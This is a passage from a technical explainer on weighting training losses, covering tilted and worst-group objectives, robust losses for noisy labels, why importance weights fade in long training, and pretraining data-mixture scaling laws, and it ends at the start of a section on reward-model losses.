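The ratio between two weights depends only on t times the difference between the losses. At t = 1, the last example has e^2.8 (about 16) times the weight of each of the others. Multiplying every loss by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying t by ten, so a value of t that works for losses averaged over tokens will be far too large for losses summed over tokens.

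The weights also depend on which examples the program processes together. If it splits the four examples into two micro-batches, computes a tilted loss for each and averages the two, the last example gets 47% of the weight at t = 1 instead of 85%. With one example per micro-batch, the tilt disappears because the logarithm cancels the exponential. Yıldırım and colleagues avoid this by dropping the logarithm, which gives each example a weight of exp(t·ℓ) regardless of the rest of the batch. That weight can become very large when t is positive, and in their regression test they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its usual value.

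A negative tilt can give the loss more than one minimum. In the earlier example with the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, squared loss with t = −1 has one minimum at θ = 0, where the tilted loss is 0.22, and another at θ = 10, where it is 1.61. Gradient descent that starts above about 5.1 ends at 10, because from there the four zeros have the high losses and get almost no weight. What counts as an outlier depends on the current model, so a poor starting point can make the method ignore the good data. A positive tilt does not cause this problem, because the tilted loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum whenever the individual losses are.

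### What tilting achieved on noisy and unequal data

Li and colleagues tested negative tilts on the chemical-compound data described earlier, with t = −2 throughout. With 20%, 40% and 80% of the targets corrupted, the tilted loss gave test errors of 1.08, 1.10 and 1.68. Absolute loss did almost as well at 20% but much worse at the higher levels. Training on the clean examples alone never gave an error above 1.07.

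The method succeeded with four-fifths of the data wrong because the wrong targets were random. They followed no particular line, while the clean fifth did, and a strong negative tilt can settle on the pattern that fits a compact set of points very well. Li and colleagues also tried artificial data in which the corrupted points had a structure of their own. With 80% corruption in that data, the tilted loss could fit the corrupted points instead.

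The tilted loss had a smaller advantage in image classification. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing a share of the labels at random. With 40% of the labels replaced, accuracy was 71.9% for the average loss and 76.8% for the tilted loss. With 80% replaced, accuracy was 28.4% for the average loss and 45.5% for the tilted loss, while a model trained only on the clean examples reached 79.2%.

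Tilting worked better when losses were grouped by annotator. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, 20 simulated annotators always gave the right label and 80 labelled at random. Li and colleagues averaged each annotator's losses and applied the negative tilt to those averages. Accuracy reached 82.5%, the same as when all the random annotators were removed. A single high loss can come from a wrong label or a rare example, but rare examples alone probably don't explain high losses on nearly all of an annotator's labels.

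Li and colleagues used positive tilts to make principal component analysis fairer. This method compresses data into fewer dimensions and loses some information. They split a dataset on credit defaults into people with more and less education and tilted the two groups' losses. At t = 10 the gap between the groups narrowed, and at t = 200 they lost almost the same amount of information. Li and colleagues also proved that, for linear models with squared or logistic loss, raising a positive t never increases the highest loss at the solution and never decreases the average one.

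*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory of negative tilts to very large losses. It bounds the gap between the tilted loss on n training examples and the true average loss on new data. If the mean square of the losses is finite, this bound shrinks like 1/√n, provided that t moves towards zero at the same rate. The paper also bounds the effect of contaminated training data. That bound contains the distance between the clean and contaminated distributions divided by t², so a stronger tilt reduces the effect of contamination but increases other terms. The plain average has no bound in terms of that distance when losses have no upper limit, because even a tiny share of bad data can then change it by any amount.

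Aminian and colleagues used the bound to choose t for a logistic regression on 1,000 examples. When outliers made up 35% of the training set, the loss on clean data was 0.30 with the average, 0.20 with the t from the bound, and 0.16 with the best t found by search. The method is hard to apply because it requires the distance between the clean and contaminated data, which practitioners rarely know. A small, carefully checked validation set is a more practical way to choose t.

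### Averaging only the worst cases

Suppose the labels are reliable and the concern is a rare, severe failure. Such a failure barely changes the average loss, since one loss of 5 among 10,000 examples adds only 0.0005. A model that reduces that loss to zero but does 0.0006 worse on every other example would have a worse average.

Tilting can correct this, but the right strength is hard to guess. If the other 9,999 losses are 0.2, the severe failure has 0.01% of the weight at t = 0, 1.2% at t = 1, 60% at t = 2, and nearly all of it at t = 5.

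Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses. Its parameter is easier to set because it is a fraction of the data. For the four losses above, CVaR is 3.0 at α = 25%, 1.6 at α = 50% and 0.90 at α = 100%. Among 10,000 examples with α = 1%, it averages the worst 100, so the loss of 5 contributes 0.05, a hundred times its contribution to the overall average. The average top-k loss from the earlier comparison with artificial datasets is CVaR with α = k/N. In training, α has to be large enough for the batch size, since 1% of a batch of 32 is less than one example.

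Value at risk sounds similar but has nearly the opposite effect. It is the threshold that only a fraction α of the losses exceed, so minimising it ignores how large those losses are. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023) note in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* that value at risk is also very hard to minimise exactly, because it is usually neither smooth nor convex, and they propose a tilted approximation.

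All the rules that favour high losses are forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which prepares the model for the worst mixture of examples that it might meet:

min over θ of max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here q is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the practitioner decides which sets are allowed. If every q is allowed, all the weight goes to the highest loss. If no weight may exceed 1/(αN), the result is CVaR. The tilted loss with positive t allows every q but subtracts a penalty for moving away from equal weights, (1/t) Σᵢ qᵢ log(N qᵢ). At t = 1, the weighted average of the four losses is 2.57 and the penalty is 0.79, which gives the 1.78 in the table.

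Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that allowing a broad range of q can prepare a model for mixtures that will never occur, such as one consisting only of mislabelled examples. Their alternative, group DRO, restricts q to mixtures of predefined groups.

### Worst-group training

The worst mixture of groups puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss, so group DRO minimises that loss, called the worst-group loss. In practice, it keeps a weight for each group. It multiplies each weight by an exponential of the group's current loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and uses them in the next gradient step. Sagawa and colleagues found that this added less than 5% to the training time.

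They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer:

- Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to identify hair colour. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
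- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" often appear in contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples have such a word where the second sentence does follow.

A model can score well on average by relying on the background, the person's gender or the negation word, but fail on the groups where that clue points to the wrong label. The table compares the average loss, group DRO, and a simpler method that samples every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods before comparing them. Each cell gives the worst group's test accuracy, with overall accuracy in parentheses.

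| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal sampling achieves most of the gain on the image datasets. On MultiNLI it does slightly worse than training on the average loss, because the smallest group is not the hardest to fit and giving it extra weight leaves less for the others. Group DRO weights groups by their loss instead of their size.

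These gains required strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit the training data. With ordinary settings, both the average loss and group DRO reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, which left group DRO almost nothing to correct. Worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% under both objectives on CelebA and about 66% under both on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than the average loss in this setting, though on Waterbirds it scored 76.9% against 60.0%. The next decision deals with the general problem of weights on examples losing their effect in large networks.

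They then raised the penalty on large parameter values from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, so that the model could no longer fit every training example. Under the average loss, the model fit the common cases at the expense of the rare ones, and worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. Under group DRO, it was 84.6% and 86.7%. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early did. The choice of objective mattered once regularisation prevented the model from fitting all groups well at the same time.

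Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This raises the loss more for smaller groups, to allow for their larger drop in accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

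Group DRO compares groups by their current losses, without accounting for how far each loss can fall. If the labels in one group are no better than coin flips, its logistic loss can't go below 0.69. The loss of any other group can then rise to 0.69 without changing the objective. Training can therefore put all the weight on a noisy group that doesn't improve, while the other groups get worse. The same dilemma arises with individual examples, which can have high losses because they are wrong or because they are rare.

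### Worst groups in recent work and in language models

The idea is still used where the mix of cases may change. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to patients grouped by the medical tests they have had. The size of each group reflects how often doctors ordered those tests, so an average over past patients may be a poor guide to future ones. Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, but not when the model is in use (*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, 2026).

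For language models, defining the groups is often the difficult step. *RobustDebias* (2026), which aims to reduce social bias, groups training sentences by the demographic terms they contain, such as those for gender or religion. In preference training, examples can also be grouped by who made the comparisons. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to groups with high losses and adjusts for group size. Whether the worst-off group should determine a model's behaviour is a separate question about how to combine people's judgments.

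Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group mathematics problems without labels. They sort the problems by how often the policy has recently solved them within eight attempts, and update the groups as the policy improves. They keep a running average of each group's training loss and multiply the advantages of the group's responses by the exponential of that average. They prove that exponential weights of this kind minimise a smooth version of the worst-group loss, which exceeds the true worst-group loss by at most log(B)/t for B groups, or 0.23 for ten groups and t = 10. Apart from a constant, this smooth version is the tilted loss applied to group averages.

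The experiments used Qwen3 base models of three sizes and measured how often at least one of eight attempts at a test problem was correct. Compared with standard GRPO, this share rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, single-attempt accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. The main comparison uses the best checkpoint of each run, which can inflate noisy results, although the baseline had the same benefit.

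Most of the extra weight went to problems that the policy solved within eight attempts 60% to 90% of the time, not to those it never solved, so the gains don't show that the hardest problems should get the most weight. The weight went there partly because the method tracks the policy-gradient loss rather than the failure rate. Reweighting also can't help when every sampled response is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. This is useful when a problem has a wrong answer key. Such a problem looks like the hardest of all, but its weight has no effect as long as no response matches the key.

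In a separate experiment, Panaganti and colleagues obtained similar gains without changing the loss weights. They generated more responses for some groups and fewer for others, keeping the average number per problem the same, and the three models reached 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%. Hard problems seem to benefit from extra attention, but raising their loss weight is only one way to provide it.

### Capping or dropping high losses

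When high losses mostly come from errors, the aim is to limit their influence. The Huber loss does this through the per-example loss. For an error r and a threshold δ, it is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and limits the gradient of large errors to a size of δ. For the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 with δ = 1, the constant prediction that minimizes the total loss is 0.25. At that value, each zero contributes a gradient of size 0.25, and together they balance the gradient of size 1 from the ten. If the ten becomes 1,000, the best prediction is still 0.25.

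A trimmed loss drops a fixed share of the highest losses and averages the rest. Dropping the highest of the five gives exactly 0. A bounded loss has a ceiling, so moving an already distant point further away changes almost nothing. One bounded loss for classifiers is the generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the given label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 1/q, whereas −log p has no limit. Its gradient is that of −log p multiplied by p^q, so with q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.93 and one at p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.04. Apart from a constant, this is the tilted loss without its logarithm, with t = −q, so a negative tilt and a bounded loss can be the same method.

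These rules differ in how much corruption they can withstand. The usual measure is the largest share of the data that someone could change to any values without moving the answer arbitrarily far. That share is zero for squared loss, because changing a single point can move the answer any distance. No reasonable rule can withstand changes to half the data, because the changed points could then pass for the real dataset.

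- The Huber loss withstands just under half when the model is a single number. In regression it protects against wrong targets but not against extreme inputs, because the gradient also contains the input, and one huge input can still dominate.
- A trimmed loss withstands at most the share that it drops. If it drops 10% of the examples and 15% are wrong, the remaining 5% have their full effect.
- A bounded loss can approach half when the good data is tightly clustered compared with the distance at which the ceiling applies, but it withstands less when the good data is spread out.

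When the chemical-compound data contained random errors, the Huber loss had test errors of 1.16, 1.78 and 4.74 at 20%, 40% and 80% corruption, almost the same as absolute loss. The Huber loss limits each bad point's influence but doesn't remove it, so many bad points together can still change the result. With a negative tilt, a very distant point has almost no influence.

### Tilting within groups and between them

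The main objection to all these protections is that they also discard minority cases. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of their training set. If the model relies on the background, these images will have some of the highest losses, and a rule that drops the top 2% could remove all of them. The model would then reach a low training loss without learning that the background can be misleading.

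The objection is sound if the loss is the only information available, but group labels offer a way round it. Li and colleagues apply one tilt, τ, to the examples within each group, and another, t, to the results:

R_g = (1/τ) log [ average over group g of exp(τ·ℓᵢ) ]

J = (1/t) log [ (1/N) Σ_g n_g exp(t·R_g) ]

where n_g is the size of group g. With a negative τ and a positive t, an example counts less if its loss is high compared with the rest of its group, and a group counts more if its typical loss is high.

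Suppose a common group has seven examples with a loss of 0.2 each and one mislabelled example with a loss of 3.0, while a rare group has two correctly labelled examples with a loss of 1.5 each. The table shows how each rule divides the weight.

| Rule | Seven ordinary examples | Mislabelled example | Two rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Single tilt, t = 2 | 2% | 89% | 9% |
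| Single tilt, t = −2 | 98% | 0.05% | 2% |
| Two tilts, τ = −2 and t = 2 | 25% | 0.01% | 75% |

Either single tilt makes one of the two mistakes, and the double tilt avoids both.

Li and colleagues tested the double tilt on an HIV-1 dataset with one example of the rare class for every 20 of the common one. They trained once with clean labels and once after randomly reshuffling 30% of them. If the chosen examples swap labels among themselves, reshuffling makes about 29% of the labels naming the rare class wrong, but only about 1.4% of those naming the common class. The table gives test accuracy on the rare class.

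| Objective | Clean labels | 30% reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 50.3% | 24.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 50.3% | 32.4% |
| A form of DRO without groups | 62.2% | 5.1% |
| Focal loss, which gives more weight to poorly classified examples | 80.6% | 56.5% |
| Double tilt | 83.6% | 77.8% |

DRO without groups helped when high losses came from rare examples and did great harm when many of them came from errors. The generalised cross-entropy did somewhat better than the average loss on noisy labels and matched it exactly on clean ones, probably because tuning chose a setting that makes the two losses nearly identical. The double tilt used τ = −2 on the noisy data and t = 50 at this class ratio. These results come from one small dataset with random errors, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

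Whether the double tilt works also depends on what the groups represent. If most labels in a group are wrong in the same way, their losses are all high and none stands out within the group, so the positive t gives the whole group more weight. Groups defined by annotator therefore need a negative tilt between them. The negative τ also reduces the weight of a rare type of case inside a larger group, as if it were an error.

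### Choosing a rule and recognising failure

The easiest way to decide how much the highest losses should count is to read a random sample of the examples that produce them. If most are mislabelled, high losses should count less, and if most are correct, they can safely count more. This works best after a short period of training, when the model has learned the common patterns but has not yet memorised the wrong labels.

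| Situation | Suitable rule | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are mostly right and total performance is what matters | Average loss | Overall accuracy is high, but a recognisable group does badly |
| Labels are reliable, rare failures are costly, and nobody has defined groups | CVaR or a mild positive tilt | A few examples hold most of the weight and turn out to be wrong, or the average loss climbs |
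| Labels are reliable and the important groups are known | Group DRO with strong regularisation | The worst group does far better in training than in testing, or one group keeps a high weight without improving |
| Numerical targets contain scattered errors | Huber or absolute loss | One extreme input still moves the fit |
| Many labels are wrong and rare cases matter little | Trimmed or bounded loss, or a negative tilt | The ignored examples share a topic, source or group, or the result changes with the starting point |
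| Labels contain errors and known rare groups matter | Double tilt | A group with systematic errors receives most of the weight |

A handful of test examples isn't enough to judge the worst group's accuracy. With 50 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of almost six points, so an apparent gain of five points could easily be chance. Errors in the test labels can also make a model that correctly ignored bad training labels look worse than one that learned them.

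## Weighting examples and making the weights take effect

A loss-based rule weights each example by how badly the model currently fits it. Practitioners also set weights in advance using what they know about the data, such as how common each class is, how the training set differs from the data the model will be used on, or how good each source is. These weights can have a large effect on the trained model or almost none, depending on the loss function and the length of training.

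### Reasons for unequal weights

Suppose a training set contains 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs. The cats have 90% of the total weight in the average loss, so a model that can't fit every photograph will mostly fit cats. Giving each dog photograph nine times the weight of each cat photograph makes the two classes count equally. In general, an example from class c gets a weight of 1/π_c, where π_c is the class's share of the training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, note that with unlimited data this optimises balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the separate classes. They add that practitioners often use a milder weight, 1/π_c^γ, with γ tuned between 0 and 1.

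Class weights are a special case of importance weights, which correct for a known difference between the training data and the target. If p(x) is the density of example x in the training data and q(x) its density among the cases that matter, the importance weight is q(x)/p(x). The average over the training data then equals the average over the target, because p(x) cancels:

Σₓ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x) = Σₓ q(x) · ℓ(x)

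If 80% of the training questions are short and 20% are long, but users will ask equal numbers of each, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for short questions and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for long ones. Weighting can't make up for a kind of question that is missing from the training set, because p(x) is then zero. Very large weights reduce the effective sample size, since a few examples then determine most of the average.

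Differences in quality are harder to turn into numbers, because it isn't obvious how much more an edited encyclopedia should count than a web forum. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an early method that set each example's weight by comparing the direction of its gradient with a held-out validation set, so that noisy or mislabelled examples counted less. It also cites a formal account in which selecting data and mixing sources are both forms of weighting. Selection gives each example a weight of 0 or 1, and mixing gives every example from a source the same weight.

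### Weighting the loss or sampling more often

A practitioner can draw an example five times as often instead of multiplying its loss by five. The two methods have the same objective, but *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that they can behave very differently in training.

Suppose a group makes up a share f of the training data and a share a of the target distribution. Reweighting multiplies the group's losses by a/f, while resampling draws from the group with probability a. Both give the same expected gradient but different variances. The group's contribution to the mean squared gradient is proportional to a²/f under reweighting and to a under resampling. For a = 0.6 and f = 0.1, these are 3.6 and 0.6. If each step uses one example, reweighting trains on the group in one step out of ten at six times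 the usual step size, while resampling does so in six steps out of ten at the usual size.

An and colleagues built a loss with two minima, the better of which belongs to the underrepresented group. Their stability conditions simplify to a maximum learning rate of 2 for resampling and 2f/a for reweighting. With the shares above, the limit for reweighting is 0.33 at the better minimum and 4.5 at the worse one. At a learning rate of 0.5, a reweighted run started near the better minimum moved to the worse one after a few steps, while a resampled run stayed near the better one. In a second example, with V-shaped losses, reweighting failed in the same way at a learning rate of 0.12.

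These toy problems use one data point per step. Larger batches reduce the variance of both methods, so the difference between them should matter less when every batch contains many examples from the rare group. Sampling also has drawbacks, because drawing rare examples more often repeats them, and discarding common examples wastes data.

### Why weights can fade during training

Importance weighting was standard long before anyone closely studied its effect on large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, with nine random seeds each. They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data, without regularisation.

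Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end they had no clear effect on that number, and every model had a test accuracy between 80% and 85%. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weights but different random seeds. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some random variation. Even so, changing the weights altered the final predictions about as little as changing the seed.

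The effect took a long time to disappear, and the predictions began to converge well after the network had classified every training image correctly. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four.

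They also tested the most common use of class weights. They removed part of one class from the training set and reduced the weight of the other class to compensate. The network still assigned too many images to the larger class, so the weights didn't undo the effect of removing examples.

The explanation lies in the shape of the loss. For a classifier with labels +1 and −1, the margin m is the label times the model's output, so it is positive for a correct prediction and grows with confidence. At large margins the logistic loss is almost exactly exp(−m), and a weight of 10 gives

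10 · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln 10)) ≈ exp(−(m − 2.3))

The weight has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the margin, which is a large change if margins are around 3 but negligible if they are around 100. Margins keep growing because, once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its outputs lowers every loss.

The simplest case has one positive example at x = 1, with weight 10, and one negative example at x = −1, with weight 1. The model's output is s(x − b), where b is the position of the boundary and s is the scale. For a given s, the weighted exponential loss is lowest at b = −ln 10/(2s). The table compares this with the best boundary for a loss that falls like 1/m.

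| Scale s | Boundary with exp(−m) | Boundary with 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| 5 | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| 20 | −0.06 | −0.52 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.52 |

At first the weight keeps the boundary well away from the positive example. As s grows, the boundary under the exponential loss returns to the midpoint, where it would be without weights, while the boundary under the 1/m loss doesn't move.

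*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved a general version for linear models when a straight boundary can separate the training data. Whatever the weights, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest examples. The paper's bound on the remaining difference shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. The weights affect only the speed, and training is faster when the examples nearest the boundary have the most weight.

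Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 10 is the same as including ten copies of it, and extra copies don't change which points are nearest to the boundary. The effect of drawing the same rare examples more often should therefore fade as the effect of weighting them does. Removing examples can have a lasting effect because it changes the set of points.

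### Keeping the weights effective

One remedy is to stop the margins from growing. A penalty on large parameter values, which group DRO also needed, limits the scale of the outputs. If it holds s at 5 in the table, the boundary stays at −0.23. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the weights' effect in their networks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. The weights also kept some effect after 1,000 epochs in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

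Byrd and Lipton object that a penalty makes the effect of a weight depend on an unrelated setting. A practitioner who changes the penalty for other reasons also changes the balance between the classes. The objection is fair, but practitioners can still tune the weight and the penalty together on validation data that resembles the target.

Another option is to train fewer parameters. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study weighting when only a network's last layer is retrained and there are too few parameters to fit the data perfectly. They also cite earlier evidence that weights affect larger networks less than smaller ones.

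Early stopping works because weights affect training most at the start. Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined this with four classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without weights, a small network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, but it began to distinguish the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, all the classes improved together, and the network had learned them by about step 70.

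To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replaced the network with a product of two matrices, one holding the classifier and the other a freely adjustable set of features for each example. They also replaced the logistic loss with squared error. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to the strength of that distinction in the label data. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, learning to tell two rare classes apart takes √R times as long as learning to tell two common ones apart. That is 3.2 times as long for R = 10 and 10 times for R = 100.

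The remedy in this model is to weight each example by one over the square root of its class's frequency. The two common classes then become distinguishable from each other at the same time as the two rare ones do. The distinction between common and rare comes later, by 13% for R = 10 and by at most 41% for any R. Training ends with the same outputs with or without the weights, so the weights change only the order of learning.

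By the same calculation, full inverse-frequency weights would overcorrect, making the model learn the rare classes first. The MNIST network used full weights without an obvious reversal, so the small model is only a rough guide to real training. However, Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that several earlier experiments also found the square root to be robust. It is a sensible starting point when there is no time for a search.

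Wang and colleagues instead changed the loss to one that resembles the logistic loss up to a margin of 1 and falls like 1/m beyond it. This polynomial tail works because the position of the best boundary then depends on the weights and not on the scale, as the last column of the table shows. They proved that, for linear models, the weights continue to affect the boundary however long training lasts.

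They tested the loss on 10:1 mixtures of cat and dog photographs and on a small sample of CelebA, the celebrity dataset from the work on group DRO. All the networks kept training after they had fit every training example. With importance weights, the polynomial loss did better than the usual logistic loss in every comparison, by up to 9 points of test accuracy. The gain was largest with weights more extreme than the importance ratio. Under their theory for one kind of imbalanced data, the weight should be the cube of the ratio, or 1,000 for a 10:1 imbalance, but they used powers of 1.5 and 2, the largest that trained stably.

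Early stopping helped both losses, and the polynomial loss still did better on the cats and dogs data. Discarding part of the larger class and then training with an ordinary loss was also a strong baseline. Changing the loss is therefore most useful when the training set is too small to discard any of it and the model has to fit it completely.

A practitioner can check whether weights have an effect by training with equal weights, the intended weights and much more extreme ones. If even the extreme weights change the held-out predictions for each class less than changing the random seed does, the weights have no useful effect.

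### Language models trained for one epoch

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, and they can't predict it perfectly because the same words can continue in many ways. The theoretical result is different for such data. Xu and colleagues also analysed linear models on data that no boundary can separate. They found that, for the part of the data that prevents separation, the weights determine where training ends up, however long it lasts. The earlier example of one prompt with two different answers works the same way.

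Weights should therefore keep their effect in ordinary pretraining. This is an inference, because the proof covers linear classifiers and the experiments on fading trained models on classification tasks for many epochs.

The inference is weaker for fine-tuning. A large model can memorise a small set of written answers over several epochs, and −log p has an exponential tail once p is close to 1, so the weights on the memorised answers could start to lose their effect. The BERT result suggests that the effect would rarely disappear completely within three or four epochs.

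### Mixture weights for pretraining sources

A pretraining corpus combines sources such as web pages, books, code and encyclopedias, and the mixture weights are the shares of training tokens from each. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) formally defines the problem as finding the shares that give the lowest loss on a chosen target, for a fixed model size and number of training tokens. The target has its own weights, which can differ from the training shares. For example, the best mixture for a model that must write code might still contain mostly web text.

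Developers long chose the shares by trial and error. DoReMi (2023) was an early attempt to find them with a small model and reuse them for a large one. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, instead fit a formula to many small runs and use it to predict the loss of larger ones:

L = E + 1/(Σᵢ Cᵢ hᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here hᵢ is the share of source i, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants estimated from the small runs. They fitted the formula to models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters and tested it on models with 3 and 7 billion. For the seven sources in their text corpus, the average prediction error ranged from 0.3% for a collection of web pages to 4.5% for Wikipedia. In further tests, about 10 different mixtures were enough to fit the formula for four sources, and about 20 for six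 or eight.

They then trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. The table shows accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and the median score on a collection of other tasks.

| Mixture | MMLU | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best predicted for OpenHermes, a set of high-quality instructions | 37 | 58 |
| Best predicted for the average training source | 32 | 56 |
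| Equal shares | 30 | 53 |
| Shares proportional to source size | 25 | 52 |

MMLU has four options per question, so the last model did no better than guessing. Choosing the target made as much difference as optimising the mixture, since the MMLU scores in the first and second rows differ by more than those for the second row and equal shares. But the benefit was uneven. On one set of difficult science questions, the proportional mixture scored 43 and the other three scored 40.

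In this formula, the best mixture is the same at every scale, which may not be true. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a version that lets the mixture interact with scale. For models trained on text and images, it predicted that documents containing both become less important as the number of tokens grows. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) warns more strongly that the importance of sources at small scale can be misleading about training at full scale. Small runs at two or more sizes can reveal such a shift before the full-scale run. Mixture methods are already used to build open models. In *Olmix*, Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026) validated theirs at scale for OLMo 3.

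Shukor and colleagues also assume unlimited new text from every source, but the best sources are often small. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies how often to repeat them, using one unlimited general source and two limited ones. Shares proportional to the size of each source gave a lower average loss than equal shares when the limited data was scarce, but a higher one when it was plentiful. A formula fitted to two-source mixtures gave 35 repetitions of one limited source and 17 of the other, which came close to the best mixture found by search. The exact number of repetitions mattered little, especially for small sources, where a wide range gave nearly the same loss.

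When a source's share of the training data rises, the model trains on more of its text and the source also contributes more to the gradient. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Beyond Data Schedule*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, and changed only the order of the data or the weights on the losses.

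| Training method, same data | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Mixed throughout, equal loss weights | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Mixed throughout, double weight on mathematics | 32.27 | 38.59 |
| Mixed throughout, automatic weights | 32.24 | 39.80 |

Doubling the loss weight raised the mathematics score by 11 points without any additional mathematical text. The knowledge score also rose slightly, but most of the results come from single runs, so a difference of less than one point could be chance. The result suggests that weights keep their effect in pretraining, at least when they apply to whole sources.

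The automatic method, LARE, gives each source a weight proportional to one over the square root of its current loss, scaled to keep the average weight at 1. Mathematics had the lower loss and ended up with 2.4 times the weight of general knowledge. Worst-group training would do the opposite and favour the source with the higher loss. The argument for LARE is that high-loss sources tend to have noisier gradients. In a simplified classification model with random label errors, Li, Zhang and colleagues showed that the typical size of this noise grows with the square root of the loss, so dividing by that square root makes the noise similar across sources.

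The advantage persisted in a run eight times as long, on 240 billion tokens that also included code. The GSM8K score rose from 29.7 to 46.8 and the two coding scores rose by about six points each, while the MMLU score rose by 0.8. These experiments used one model size and sources whose losses differed widely. A source can also have a low loss because its text is repetitive. LARE would then give more weight to text from which the model can learn little, so its weights still need to be checked against tests of the abilities that matter.

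## Turning human comparisons into a reward-model loss

Example weights multiply existing losses, but human comparisons don't come with a loss. An annotator indicates which of two responses they prefer without scoring either one.

One step of reward-model training works as follows, with made-up scores:

1. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one.
2. The reward model scores each response separately. Suppose it gives 1.2 to the preferred response and 1.7 to the rejected one. The reward gap, which is the preferred score minus the rejected score, is −0.5.
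3. The program computes the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair, −log σ(−0.5) = 0.97, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function.
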